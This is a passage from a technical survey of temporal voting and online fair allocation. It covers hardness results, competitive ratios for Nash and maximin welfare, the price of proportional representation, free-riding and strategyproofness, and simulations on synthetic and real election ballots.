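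Maximising the minimum is computationally hard even offline. Elkind and colleagues prove in *Temporal Elections* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some series gives every voter a win, even if each voter approves exactly one alternative per round. Their proof for two alternatives starts from a logical formula and turns each variable into a round with the alternatives "true" and "false". Each clause becomes a voter who approves the values that would make the clause true and casts an empty ballot in the other rounds. Every voter can get a win exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time rule can therefore guarantee any positive fraction of the best minimum, because such a rule would give every voter a win whenever that is possible and so solve the decision problem.

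This obstacle disappears if everyone starts with one unit of utility, for example because the whole group agrees in one round. For this case, Elkind and colleagues give a randomised polynomial-time method that achieves at least 1/(4 ln n) of the best minimum with high probability. The method solves a linear program in which several alternatives can share a round, then draws each round's winner at random according to the shares. If the best minimum with shared rounds is at most 4 ln n, everyone's initial unit is already enough, so any series works. If it is higher, a randomly drawn series has a positive chance of giving everyone at least a fifth of it, and repeated draws find such a series.

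### Greedy Nash welfare and Proportional Fair

Freeman and colleagues study two online rules for maximising the product of voters' utilities. The greedy rule, called online MNW above, picks the alternative that maximises the product at the end of the current round. While some voters have zero utility, it first maximises the number of voters with positive utility. Proportional Fair, a rule from computer networking, picks the alternative with the largest sum of percentage increases in the voters' utilities. It therefore gives a voter whose utility so far is u a weight of 1/u, and gives voters with zero utility priority over all others.

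The two rules can differ from the first round. Suppose two voters twice face the three alternatives from the earlier example, which give them utilities of (3, 0), (0, 3) or (1, 1):

| | Greedy rule | Proportional Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities after round 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 0) or (0, 3) |
| Utilities after round 2 | (4, 1), (1, 4) or (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Product after round 2 | 4 | 9 |

The greedy rule chooses the compromise because it is the only alternative with a positive product. Proportional Fair never chooses it, because whatever weights the voters have, 3 points for one of them count for more than 1 point for each. Proportional Fair does better over two rounds, but it would have left one voter with nothing if the series had ended after the first.

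The rules can also disagree when both voters have positive utility. Suppose voter 1 has 1 so far and voter 2 has 3. The first alternative would add 2 and 3 to their utilities, and the second would add 3 and 1. The products of their utilities would be 3 × 6 = 18 and 4 × 4 = 16, so the greedy rule picks the first. The sums of proportional increases are 2/1 + 3/3 = 3 and 3/1 + 1/3 = 10/3, so Proportional Fair picks the second. The rules disagree because Proportional Fair ignores the product of the two gains, which is 6 for the first alternative and 3 for the second, while the greedy rule counts it. This product matters less as the voters' utilities grow, because a single round then changes them by only a small fraction.

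Freeman and colleagues also show that four conditions lead to Proportional Fair. When everyone has positive utility, three of them are enough, as the same example illustrates:

1. Multiplying all of one voter's numbers by a constant must not change the choice. We can therefore triple voter 1's numbers, so that both voters have 3 so far. Voter 1 now values the alternatives at 6 and 9, and voter 2 still values them at 3 and 1.
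2. When all voters have the same utility so far, replacing each voter with single-minded voters, one for every point she gives an alternative, must not change the choice. This produces 6 + 3 = 9 supporters of the first alternative and 9 + 1 = 10 of the second.
3. Among single-minded voters with equal utility so far, the alternative with the most supporters must win, so the second wins.

The fourth condition gives priority to voters who have nothing yet. The greedy rule meets only the first and third.

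Freeman and colleagues tested both rules on data from twelve programs that shared a computer system. In each of 497 rounds, two programs could receive extra power, which gave 66 possible pairs, and a program's utility was the number of tasks it completed. Both rules achieved about 80% of the best offline product of utilities. If all twelve programs fell short by the same proportion, each lost about 2% of its utility. The greedy rule did slightly better, mainly in short series. A third algorithm, which has theoretical guarantees when rounds arrive in random order, did relatively poorly. The order in this data was far from random, because a program that benefited from extra power in one round was likely to benefit in the next.

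### Worst-case bounds for the product

Freeman and colleagues give no worst-case ratio for either rule. If each round has a single winner, the example with three voters shows that no finite ratio is possible.

Finite ratios are possible for private goods that a rule can divide, such as time on a shared computer. *Online Nash Social Welfare Maximization with Predictions* (Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2022) studies this case. It measures Nash welfare by the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n people's utilities, so that the ratio describes a typical person's loss.

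Dividing every item equally gives each of n people 1/n of her total value for all items, so the ratio is at most n. With T items, the ratio is also at most T. Banerjee and colleagues show that without information about the future, no online rule achieves a ratio of lower order than min(n, T).

To see why, suppose an adversary chooses what each person wants. All n people want the first item. After each item is divided, the remaining person who got the smallest share of it stops wanting any later items. Each new item is worth far more to those who remain than all earlier ones together. The first person to drop out got at most 1/n of her most valuable item, the second at most 1/(n − 1), and so on. With hindsight, each person could have received all of the last item she wanted. The ratio of hindsight welfare to online welfare is therefore close to the nth root of 1 × 2 × … × n, which is about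 n/e, or about 370 for 1,000 people.

The greedy rule can also have a ratio of order n, because it favours people who have little so far even if they hardly want the current item. For example, a person with a utility of 0.001 gets all of an item she values at 0.001, since this doubles her utility, even if someone with a utility of 1 values the item at 0.4.

### What predicted totals achieve

Banerjee and colleagues improve the ratio from order n to order log n by assuming that the rule has a prediction of each person's total value for all items. Their Set-Aside Greedy rule divides half of every item equally, which guarantees each person 1/(2n) of her total. It allocates the other half greedily, but counts this guaranteed amount as if she already had it, so that nobody appears to have almost nothing merely because her valuable items have yet to arrive.

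*The Long Arm of Nashian Allocation in Online p-Mean Welfare Maximization* (2025) gives a short proof for a version of this rule. We scale each person's total value to 1 and assume for now that each person starts with 1/n and that the rule allocates whole items greedily.

1. The rule gives each tiny piece of an item to the person for whom value divided by current utility is highest. This ratio is also the increase in the sum of the logarithms of all utilities.
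2. Take any other way of dividing the items, including the best one. If it gives the piece to someone else, her value divided by her utility at that moment is no higher, and dividing by her final utility makes it lower still.
3. Adding this up over all pieces, the total increase in the logarithms is at least the sum over all people of (her utility under the other division) / (her final utility under the rule).
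4. Each person's utility rises from 1/n to at most 1 + 1/n, so its logarithm rises by at most ln(n + 1). The average of the ratios in step 3 is therefore at most ln(n + 1), and so is their geometric mean.

Setting aside half of every item to provide the starting amounts doubles the bound to 2 ln(n + 1). For 1,000 people, the bound is about 14, compared with about 370 without predictions.

If the predictions underestimate everyone's total by a factor of d, the ratio grows by only an amount of order log d. Overestimates multiply the ratio by the geometric mean of the errors, so overestimating the total of one person in 1,000 by a factor of 1,000 raises it by less than 1%. Banerjee and colleagues prove that even with exact totals, no online rule can achieve a ratio of order (log n)^(1−ε) for any positive ε.

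Known totals help the worst-off person less. In an example with nine people in three groups of three, everyone's total is 1 and each item is worth 1/2 to anyone who wants it. Each group first shares one item that all three members want. Two members of each group later have an item to themselves, while the third must share the final item with the third members of the other groups. Since nothing distinguishes the members of a group when its first item is divided, an online rule can do no better than divide it equally. The three people who share the final item then get 1/6 from each of their two items, or 1/3 in total. In hindsight, everyone could have had 5/9. With n people in √n groups, the ratio of the worst-off person's value in hindsight to their value online grows to about √n/2.

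*The Long Arm of Nashian Allocation* shows that √n is the right order, apart from smaller factors. Its rule for the worst-off person still relies on the greedy product rule, with an extra part that helps the few people who would otherwise end up with very little. For divisible private goods, the best possible ratios are roughly as follows:

| Objective | No information about the future | Known totals |
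|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 1 | 1 |
| Geometric mean of utilities | order n | order log n |
| Utility of the worst-off person | order n | order √n |

### Public goods with a limited budget

Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues (2022), in *Proportionally Fair Online Allocation of Public Goods with Predictions*, apply the same approach to goods that benefit many voters at once. One project arrives in each of T rounds, and the rule decides what fraction of it to fund. The fractions may add up to at most a fixed budget B. The aim is to keep the following average small for every alternative way of spending the budget:

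(1/n) × the sum over all voters of (her utility under the alternative) / (her utility under the rule)

If this average never exceeds α, the geometric mean of utilities is within a factor of α of the best possible. The outcome is also in the core up to a factor of α.

Without predictions, the best possible α is of order T/B, even with only one voter. Suppose there are 100 rounds and a budget of 1, and each project is worth far more to the voter than all earlier ones together. The rule must fund some project at 1% or less. If all later projects are worthless, she gets about 1% of what she could have had. Predictions of voters' total values reduce α to order log(T/B), which is optimal.

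If voters only approve or reject each project and the budget is 1, an online rule can achieve a guarantee of order log n without predictions, and exact predictions do not improve it. When L projects arrive per round, predicted totals give a guarantee of order log(min(n, L) · T/B). This version includes private goods as a special case. *Diversity-Fair Online Selection* (2025) adapts the method to choosing at most K items in total, and decides how much to set aside using aggregate advice about the input rather than the horizon.

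These bounds assume that an adversary chooses the values. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (Onyeze, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that each voter's values are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. It shows that self-interested voters can reach an equilibrium within a factor of order log n of the core, without using money.

### Public chores

When every decision burdens someone, it is natural to count unwelcome decisions instead of welcome ones, and this changes how large a loss looks. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, the best series of decisions satisfies everyone 95 times in 100 rounds. A series that satisfies everyone 50 times provides about half as many welcome decisions, but ten times as many unwelcome ones. The competitive ratio for public chores is the number of unwelcome decisions under the online rule divided by the number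 under the best series.

An online rule can minimise the total by choosing the alternative that the fewest voters reject. But for the worst-off voter, both this rule and the rule that always minimises the largest burden so far have a ratio of order n. For the second rule, suppose n voters decide 2n rounds between p and q. In the first two rounds voter 1 rejects p and everyone else rejects q, in the next two voter 2 rejects p and everyone else rejects q, and so on. If ties go to p, the rule alternates between p and q, and everyone gets n unwelcome decisions. Choosing p every time would have given each voter two.

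No online rule has a ratio below order log n. The proof repeatedly halves a group:

1. Start with 1,024 voters. In round 1, a random half rejects one alternative and the other half rejects the other.
2. Choose one of the halves at random and split it again in round 2. All other voters now accept everything.
3. Continue until one voter is left after ten rounds.

An online rule has to decide without information about which half will face further disputes, so it goes against that half with probability 1/2 in each round. The last voter therefore has five unwelcome decisions on average. With hindsight, the group could have sided in every round with the half that faced further disputes, and each voter would have had at most one.

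A version of the exponential-weights rule matches this bound online, although Elkind and colleagues do not give an online rule that does. Computer scientists have used the same technique to spread traffic over a network. The rule takes an estimate λ ≥ 1 of the largest burden under the best series and gives a voter with d unwelcome decisions a weight of 1.5^(d/λ). Each round, it selects the alternative that raises the total weight least.

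For each voter, let d* be the number of unwelcome decisions she would have had so far under the best series. If λ is at least the true value, the sum over all voters of weight times (2 − d*/λ) starts at 2n and never rises. When voters with total weight W reject the best series' next winner, the rule raises the total weight of all voters by at most W/(2λ), which adds at most W/λ to the sum. Those voters' d* rises by 1, which subtracts at least W/λ. Since 2 − d*/λ is always at least 1, no voter's weight exceeds 2n, so no voter has more than λ · log₁.₅(2n) unwelcome decisions. Starting with λ = 1 and doubling it whenever someone exceeds this limit weakens the bound by only another constant factor.

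Finding the best series is NP-complete even offline, but Elkind and colleagues give a polynomial-time approximation that works well for small groups and long series. With n voters and T rounds, if every alternative has at least one opponent, the largest burden is at most 1 + n²/T times the minimum possible. For ten voters and 1,000 rounds, it is at most 10% above that minimum.

### The price of fairness at every step

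Requiring fairness along the way can reduce welfare even if all preferences are known. In the example with 2n rounds, suppose nobody may have more than one unwelcome decision after two rounds, more than two after four, and so on. Each pair of rounds must then include p once and q once, which leaves everyone with n unwelcome decisions instead of two. Elkind and colleagues prove that such limits at τ points can raise the largest burden by a factor of order min(τ, n), but no more. Even a single limit at the end can raise the total burden by a factor of order n.

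### The price of proportional representation

In *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting*, Teh (2026) asks how much total utility a group must give up to satisfy JR, PJR, EJR or EJR+. The price of a guarantee is the largest possible ratio between the highest total utility of any series and the highest total utility of a series that satisfies the guarantee. Teh assumes that the series has at least n rounds and that nobody submits an empty ballot. All preferences are known in advance, so the price excludes any loss from online decisions.

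Suppose ten of 100 voters always approve only z, and each of the other 90 always approves a single alternative that nobody else approves. Choosing z pleases ten voters, while any other choice pleases one.

| Rounds | Highest total | Highest total with JR | Highest total with PJR, EJR or EJR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 190 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 9,190 | 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 99,190 | 19,000 |

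JR requires only one win for each of the 90 voters, which takes 90 rounds however long the series lasts. The stronger guarantees entitle each of them to 1% of all rounds, so the price stays at about 5.3. If √n voters approve z, the same example gives a price of order √n for any horizon that is a multiple of n.

This loss depends on measuring welfare by total utility. Without a fairness requirement, maximizing the total leaves 90 of the 100 voters with nothing. Under PJR, the other ten get a tenth of the rounds, in proportion to their number, and the total falls because a win for z adds ten times as much to it as a win for any other candidate.

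For JR, Teh proves that the price is never higher than

T / (T − n + 2√n − 1)

which tends to 1 as T/n grows. The proof reserves the n rounds in which the most approved alternatives have the fewest supporters, and chooses the most approved alternative in all others. Let q be the largest number of supporters in any reserved round. In the q most popular reserved rounds, the most approved alternative wins. One of these winners alone pleases q voters, so at most n − q still need a win, and n − q reserved rounds remain for them. This keeps at least a fraction (2√n − 1)/n of the highest total for the reserved rounds. For 100 voters that is 19%, but over 1,000 rounds the reserved rounds account for at most a tenth of the overall total, so the group loses at most 8.1% of it.

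When T = n, *Temporal Elections* had already established the same price, n/(2√n − 1), for proportionality rounded down. The exact price for PJR and stronger guarantees is still unknown. Teh's general upper bound is n, well above the √n in the example.

A group that must decide online can also satisfy JR while losing little welfare over a long series. GreedyJR gives at least one new voter a win in every round until everyone has one, which takes at most n rounds if no ballot is empty. If it then chooses the most approved alternative in every remaining round, it loses at most n − 1 approvals in each of the first n rounds and none later. For ten voters and 1,000 rounds, the loss is at most 90 approvals, while the highest possible total is at least 1,000.

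### Maximising total utility under a fairness guarantee

Maximising total utility alone is easy, and local search finds an EJR series in polynomial time. However, Teh proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a series that satisfies JR can reach a given total utility, and the same holds for PJR, EJR and EJR+. These problems remain NP-complete even if ballots never change and no alternative has more than four supporters.

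The proof uses the problem of covering 3q elements with q triples from a given list. Each element is represented by a trio of voters who all approve one alternative. One member of the trio also approves every listed triple that contains the element. Four more voters approve only z. There are 9q + 4 voters and 3q + 2 rounds, so each trio is entitled to exactly one win.

A round won by z pleases four voters, and any other useful choice pleases three. The group must therefore satisfy all the trios in as few rounds as possible to get a high total. A trio's own alternative satisfies only that trio, but a triple satisfies three trios at once. The group can satisfy all the trios in q rounds exactly when q of the listed triples cover every element.

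Teh also shows that these problems are APX-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the best total on every input. In *Temporal Elections*, Elkind and colleagues show that a simple greedy method finds a series that gives every voter her proportional share rounded down, but that it is NP-hard to decide whether such a series can also have the highest possible total utility.

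Some special cases are easier. If ballots never change and there are few alternatives, only the number of times each alternative wins matters, and an integer program can find the best counts. If voters fall into a few types whose members always vote alike, Teh gives an efficient method for JR even when ballots change. For EJR, the method also requires that no group be entitled to many wins, because it has to track how many wins each type has received.

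## Strategic voting across rounds

The guarantees so far apply to the ballots that voters submit, which may not be honest. A rule that compensates voters for earlier losses gives them a reason to appear to have lost. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) studies a simple way to do this, called free-riding, in which a voter withholds approval from an alternative that will win anyway and so gets more consideration in other rounds. In the paper's example, the members of a committee planning a party all want the same pub but disagree on the date. A member who votes against the pub still gets it, and then has more influence over the date because she seems to have lost the first vote.

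This works under Sequential Phragmén, which gives voters load for the wins they share and favours voters with little load. In an example from Borodin and Lueger, three voters all approve a in round 1, and each approves only her own alternative in round 2. Suppose voter 3 would lose the tie in round 2:

| | Voter 3 is honest | Voter 3 approves only b in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner of round 1 | a | a |
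| Loads after round 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Levels of the three favourites in round 2 | 4/3, 4/3, 4/3 | 3/2, 3/2, 1 |
| Winner of round 2 | another voter's favourite | voter 3's favourite |
| Voter 3's true utility | 1 | 2 |

Free-riding can hurt everyone if too many voters try it. If each of the three voters approves a different alternative in round 1, and nobody really wants any of these alternatives, one of them still wins. The voters then get one win in total over the two rounds instead of four.

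### Which rules reward free-riding

Lackner and colleagues prove that free-riding can benefit a voter under every rule in two large families, except the rule that maximises total utility. One family is the Thiele rules, which include PAV and never give a voter's later wins more credit than her earlier ones. The other is the ordered weighted average rules, which sort the voters' utilities from lowest to highest and give lower utilities at least as much weight as higher ones. Leximin belongs to this family, with weights that fall very steeply. The result covers both offline rules and versions that decide one round at a time.

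Having all the ballots in advance does not prevent strategic voting, as offline PAV shows. Suppose four voters all approve a in round 1. In round 2, voters 1 and 2 approve b, voters 3 and 4 approve c, and c wins the tie-break. If voter 1 withholds her approval of a in round 1, a still wins. Choosing b in round 2 now adds 1 + 1/2 to the PAV score, while c adds only 1/2 + 1/2, so b wins.

Under offline leximin, free-riding in a round never lowers the voter's true utility. Under online rules it can, because the compensation may come at the wrong time. In the following example from Lackner and colleagues, an online rule makes the lowest utility so far as high as possible and breaks ties alphabetically:

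| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | b | a | b | b | b |
| Voter 2 | b | a | a | b | a |
| Voter 3 | b | a | a | c | b |
| Voters 4 and 5 | a | a | b | a | b |
| Winners if all are honest | a | a | a | b | b |
| Winners if voter 1 approves b in round 2 | a | a | b | a | a |

Voter 1 gets three wins if she is honest. If she pretends to dislike alternative *a* in round 2, she wins round 3 as compensation but loses rounds 4 and 5, so she gets only two wins.

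Lackner and colleagues also simulated 1,000 series with 20 voters and 20 rounds, with one voter free-riding in one round at a time. When free-riding changed the voter's true utility, it usually raised it. The voter ended up worse off in an average of 3.7% of these cases under Perpetual PAV and 17.2% under online leximin. Lackner and colleagues still conclude that this risk makes free-riding less tempting than it seems.

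For many online rules, deciding whether a voter can gain by free-riding over several rounds is NP-complete if she may also replace a winner with another alternative she likes. Under the offline rules, even determining who wins a given round can be NP-hard. These results offer limited protection, because a voter who knows the other ballots can easily test a single false ballot under an online rule by running the rule again. In a small group, the risk that other members will notice may deter voters more.

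### Strategyproofness over the series and within a round

A rule is strategyproof over the whole series if no voter can raise her true utility by submitting false ballots in any number of rounds while everyone else's ballots stay the same. Elkind and colleagues show that choosing the most approved alternative in every round is strategyproof in this sense. A false ballot can only take support from alternatives the voter likes or give support to ones she doesn't, and it doesn't affect other rounds.

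Borodin and Lueger know of no rule that is strategyproof in this sense and exactly satisfies a non-trivial guarantee of proportional representation. They therefore study a weaker standard, online strategyproofness, which ignores effects on later rounds. It requires that no voter can turn a loss in the current round into a win by casting a false ballot, given the ballots from earlier rounds.

They prove that a rule meets this standard if withdrawing approval from a losing alternative never changes the current winner. Suppose a voter does not approve the winner c. Her false ballot can be built up as follows:

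1. Add the alternatives she falsely approves, one at a time. Each addition either leaves the winner unchanged or makes the added alternative win. If it made a different alternative win, withdrawing the addition would change the winner again, even though the withdrawn alternative had lost.
2. Remove the alternatives she really likes but leaves off her false ballot. None of them is winning, so the winner stays the same.

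Whatever she does, the winner is still an alternative she doesn't like.

Sequential Phragmén meets the condition if it breaks ties in a fixed order. An alternative's level depends only on the loads its supporters had at the start of the round. Removing a supporter from a losing alternative cannot lower that alternative's level and does not change the others. The same argument works for the Method of Equal Shares, using the maximum payment instead of the level, and for all weighted approval methods, using total weight.

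Borodin and Lueger prove that the Method of Equal Shares is online strategyproof only for the case where the rounds it cannot decide have no winner. They leave open whether any way of deciding those rounds preserves online strategyproofness. Using Sequential Phragmén does. If a voter withdraws approval from a losing alternative, no unaffordable alternative becomes affordable, and any winner chosen by Equal Shares stays affordable. The same rule therefore decides the round whether or not the voter withdraws approval, and its winner does not change.

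Online strategyproofness is a reasonable standard if voters care mainly about the current decision or cannot predict how it will affect later ones, but it does not protect against patient voters. A voter who is confident that the popular alternative will win without her can free-ride, expecting a lower load or a larger budget to be useful later, even if she doesn't know what the later ballots will be.

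Borodin and Lueger give an example in which this works under the Method of Equal Shares. Three voters decide four rounds, each costing 3/4. They all approve a in the first three rounds, and each approves a different alternative in the last. If everyone votes honestly, each voter pays 1/4 three times and has 1/4 left, so nobody can afford the last round. If voter 3 opposes a in rounds 2 and 3, the other two pay for it alone and run out of money. Voter 3 still has 3/4 and buys the last round, so she wins four rounds instead of three. Neither false ballot helps her in the round when she casts it, so the rule is still online strategyproof.

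### The price of manipulability

False ballots can also weaken the guarantees for groups, because a rule can only respond to agreement that appears on the ballots. Borodin and Lueger call the resulting loss of representation the price of manipulability.

JR still holds if a single voter lies and gains from it. Groups without her submit the same ballots as before, so they keep their guarantee. Any group that includes her has at least one win, because she gained one by lying.

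The PJR guarantee can shrink by more. Suppose 20 of 100 voters agree in 1,000 rounds, which entitles them to 200 wins. If one of them lies, the remaining 19 are still entitled to 190. In general, with n voters, the guarantee for a group that agrees in k rounds can fall by about k/n, so the possible loss grows with the length of the series, and a group of two could lose half its guarantee.

If everyone may lie, Borodin and Lueger fall back on the guarantee for single voters, which is T/n wins, rounded down. The group of 20 might then have only ten wins between them. This bound assumes that every voter who lies does at least as well as if everyone had been honest, which may not hold when free-riders interfere with each other. If all voters always want only a but each approves a different alternative instead, a may never win. Borodin and Lueger say it is unclear whether any rule loses as much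 as their bounds allow.

### Conflicts between fairness and strategyproofness

The example with three voters and two rounds also shows that voters can manipulate every deterministic rule that maximises the lowest utility, even offline. Elkind and colleagues point out that such a rule must choose a in round 1, since otherwise at least two voters get nothing. In round 2, it can then please only one voter. If one of the other two had pretended to dislike a, the rule would have had to choose a and then her favourite to give every voter an apparent win.

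These rules can fail even the much weaker requirement that lying never improve a voter's best or worst possible result across all ballots the others might cast. But if nobody submits an empty ballot, a rule that maximises the worst-off voter's utility can meet this requirement by breaking ties in favour of voters in a fixed order.

For committee elections, Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proves a broader conflict. He considers three modest requirements for a committee with k seats:

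- If the voters split into parties with no candidates in common and at least n/k voters approve only c, then c gets a seat.
- No voter can add to her approved winners, while keeping those she already has, by leaving candidates off her ballot.
- Candidates whom nobody approves don't get seats if there are enough others.

No rule meets all three if there are at least three seats, more candidates than seats, and a number of voters divisible by k. The smallest case has three voters, three seats and four candidates. Suppose voter 1 approves a and b, voter 2 approves c, and voter 3 approves d. Then c and d must win, and we can assume that a takes the third seat. If voter 2 also approves a, the result must stay the same, or she could get both a and c by leaving a off her ballot. If voter 1 then approves only b, both b and d must win. The third seat must go to c, because if it went to a, voter 1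 could get both a and b when she likes both by leaving a off her ballot. Peters continues in this way through 14 sets of ballots, the last of which contradicts the assumption that a won the third seat.

This proof does not carry over directly to temporal voting, where the same alternative can win repeatedly. Borodin and Lueger consider it reasonable to conjecture that the conflict holds there too, but say that there is no proof. An earlier result does settle an important case, however. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022), in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*, study elections in which voters approve parties and each party can win several seats. They consider anonymous rules, which depend only on the ballots and not on who cast them. With k seats, no anonymous rule can be strategyproof and give a seat to every party that is the only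 choice of at least n/k voters, if

- k is at least 3,
- there are at least k + 1 parties, and
- n is a multiple of 2k.

They found the proof for three seats, four parties and six voters by computer and extended it to larger cases by hand.

According to Elkind and colleagues, this kind of election is equivalent to temporal voting with ballots that never change, where each seat is a round and each party is an alternative. An anonymous temporal rule that was strategyproof over the whole series and satisfied weak JR would therefore give a party election rule that Delemazure and colleagues prove impossible. No such temporal rule exists, online or offline, if T is at least 3, each round offers at least T + 1 alternatives and n is a multiple of 2T. For weak PJR, four alternatives per round are enough. The result covers only series with at most half as many rounds as voters, and there appears to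 be no proof for rules that are not anonymous.

### Serial dictatorship with approval ballots

In longer series, strategyproofness and proportionality are easier to reconcile. Serial dictatorship is strategyproof as long as nobody's true ballot is empty. On a voter's turn, an honest ballot always gets her an alternative she approves, and her ballots in other rounds have no effect. She gains nothing by appearing dissatisfied with earlier outcomes, because the rule does not compensate losses.

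As with rankings, a group can fall short of PJR only because the last cycle of turns is incomplete, and never by more than a quarter of the number of voters. The loss also depends on the group's size. After q complete cycles and r extra turns, a group of s voters has at least qs wins, while PJR entitles it to at most

Ts/n = qs + rs/n

wins, rounded down. The group therefore falls short by at most rs/n, which is less than s however long the series is.

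For example, 40 of 100 voters may be entitled to 420 wins over 1,050 rounds, and their turns guarantee them 400, or about 95%. Over 10,050 rounds, they may be entitled to 4,020 wins, and their turns guarantee them 4,000, or 99.5%. The same additive loss can be serious in a short series. If ten voters decide two rounds and the five with the last turns always agree, those five are entitled to one win but may get none, so the rule fails even weak JR.

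A small change to the rule gives the other voters more influence and keeps it strategyproof. If the voter whose turn it is approves several alternatives, the rule can choose whichever of them has the most approvals overall. She still gets a winner she approves, and the others take part in an ordinary approval vote that does not affect later rounds. Borodin and Lueger ask whether serial dictatorship in some way characterises the strategyproof rules that approach PJR in long series, or whether quite different rules can do the same.

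## Experiments with online and offline rules

A guarantee covers even the worst possible input, but most series of decisions are not designed to make a rule fail. Tests on simulated and real ballots give some idea of how the rules perform on more ordinary input. All the experiments below assume that voters vote honestly.

### Early simulations of online rules

Lackner compared online rules in a model where voters and alternatives are points in a plane. Fourteen voters cluster around one point and six around another. Their positions stay fixed for 20 rounds, and each round has five new alternatives at random positions. A voter approves the nearest alternative and any other that is at most 1.5 times as far away. On average, a voter approves 1.8 alternatives per round.

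Across 10,000 such series, Lackner measured how many voters had at least their quota of wins, rounded down, averaged over all rounds. Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Unit-Cost did best. Approval voting and Perpetual Equality did much worse, as did a random rule that draws a new order of voters each round and lets them narrow down the alternatives in turn. The random rule is proportional in the long run, but 20 rounds may be too few for luck to even out.

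He also measured inequality of influence, where each of the s supporters of a winner gets 1/s of a unit. Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota distributed influence most equally, while Perpetual PAV and Perpetual Nash did surprisingly badly. Perpetual Quota also did best under most other distributions he tried. Its good score for quotas is partly due to its design, since the rule is built to meet the same quota that the score measures.

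Equal influence alone can be a misleading measure of a rule. In one of Lackner's examples, each of 20 voters opposes the other 19 in one of 20 rounds. Siding with the lone voter every time gives everyone equal influence but only one win, while majority rule would give everyone 19.

### Clustered voters over 50 rounds

Chandak and colleagues used a similar model to compare online rules with semi-online and offline ones. They measured a voter's utility as the fraction of rounds she wins, and reported the average, 25th percentile and Gini coefficient of utility across voters. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two voters' utilities divided by twice the average utility, so it is 0 if everyone wins equally often. They used the 25th percentile instead of the minimum because the minimum was often zero.

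The voters form two or four groups, positioned differently in each of four layouts. The table gives means over 1,000 trials with 20 voters, 50 rounds and 20 new alternatives per round. Each voter approves about two alternatives.

| Groups | Measure | Approval voting | Sequential Phragmén (online) | Equal Shares (semi-online) | PAV (offline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 2/3 | Average | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
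| | 25th percentile | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| | Gini | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 20%, 20%, 20% and 40% | Average | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| | 25th percentile | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| | Gini | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 20% and 80% | Average | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| | 25th percentile | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| | Gini | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 40% and 60%, close together | Average | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
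| | 25th percentile | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| | Gini | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The choice between approval voting and a proportional rule matters far more here than the choice between an online and an offline rule. In the first layout, Sequential Phragmén raises the 25th percentile from about half a win to 11 wins in 50 rounds, and PAV adds one or two more.

Chandak and colleagues repeated the simulations with 50 voters and 40 alternatives, once with small approval sets and once with about 7.5 approvals per voter. Across all twelve combinations, PAV's average utility is 0.01 to 0.03 higher than Sequential Phragmén's, or about 0.5 to 1.5 rounds out of 50. The difference at the 25th percentile is also at most 0.03. Moving from approval voting to PAV lowers average utility by up to 0.10, and in most of these cases this loss from fairness is larger than the loss from not knowing future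 rounds.

Knowing the horizon brings no visible benefit. The Method of Equal Shares does not beat Sequential Phragmén on average utility or at the 25th percentile in any of the twelve combinations, even though Equal Shares satisfies weak EJR and Sequential Phragmén does not. The experiments do not count how often a series violates EJR or PJR, and they measure utility only at the end of the series. The figures would therefore be the same whether Equal Shares let the larger group win first and the smaller one later or the groups took turns.

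Some online rules produce more equal results than PAV. When the two groups are close together, Perpetual Quota and Perpetual Consensus both have a Gini coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.19 for PAV, but their average utility is 0.06 to 0.07 lower. Serial dictatorship has the lowest average utility in every layout because it doesn't take into account how many voters a choice would please.

In the layout with groups of 20% and 80%, the voter at the 25th percentile should belong to the majority, yet approval voting gives her only 0.13. Since the majority is tightly clustered and the overall average is 0.71, this figure looks more like an average over the worst-off quarter of voters than the 25th percentile.

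The simulated conditions also favor online rules. Voters' positions never change and every round draws its alternatives in the same way, so earlier rounds are good predictors of later ones. Random draws around fixed positions are very unlikely to produce the sudden changes in agreement that the adversary arguments rely on, so a gap of one round in 50 does not indicate how online rules would perform if a group's interests shifted or someone hostile set the agenda.

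### Election ballots from California and Colorado

Ballots from real elections have less convenient patterns. Some US counties publish anonymous records of how each voter voted in every contest, from federal offices to local ballot measures. Chandak and colleagues treated each contest as a round and each type of ballot as a separate series, since voters in different districts face different contests. This produced 41 series from Shasta County, California, and 169 from 14 counties in Colorado. The Shasta series have 32 contests and 1,682 voters on average.

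| 2022 elections | Measure | Approval voting | Sequential Phragmén | Equal Shares | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shasta County | Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| | 25th percentile | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| | Gini | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Colorado | Average | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| | 25th percentile | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| | Gini | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

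Approval voting represents the actual elections here because it picks the candidate or answer with the most votes. In a typical Shasta series, PAV would raise the number of contests won by the voter at the 25th percentile from about 8 to 11 out of 32, while the average voter would lose less than one. Chandak and colleagues find this striking but say that political data need much more analysis.

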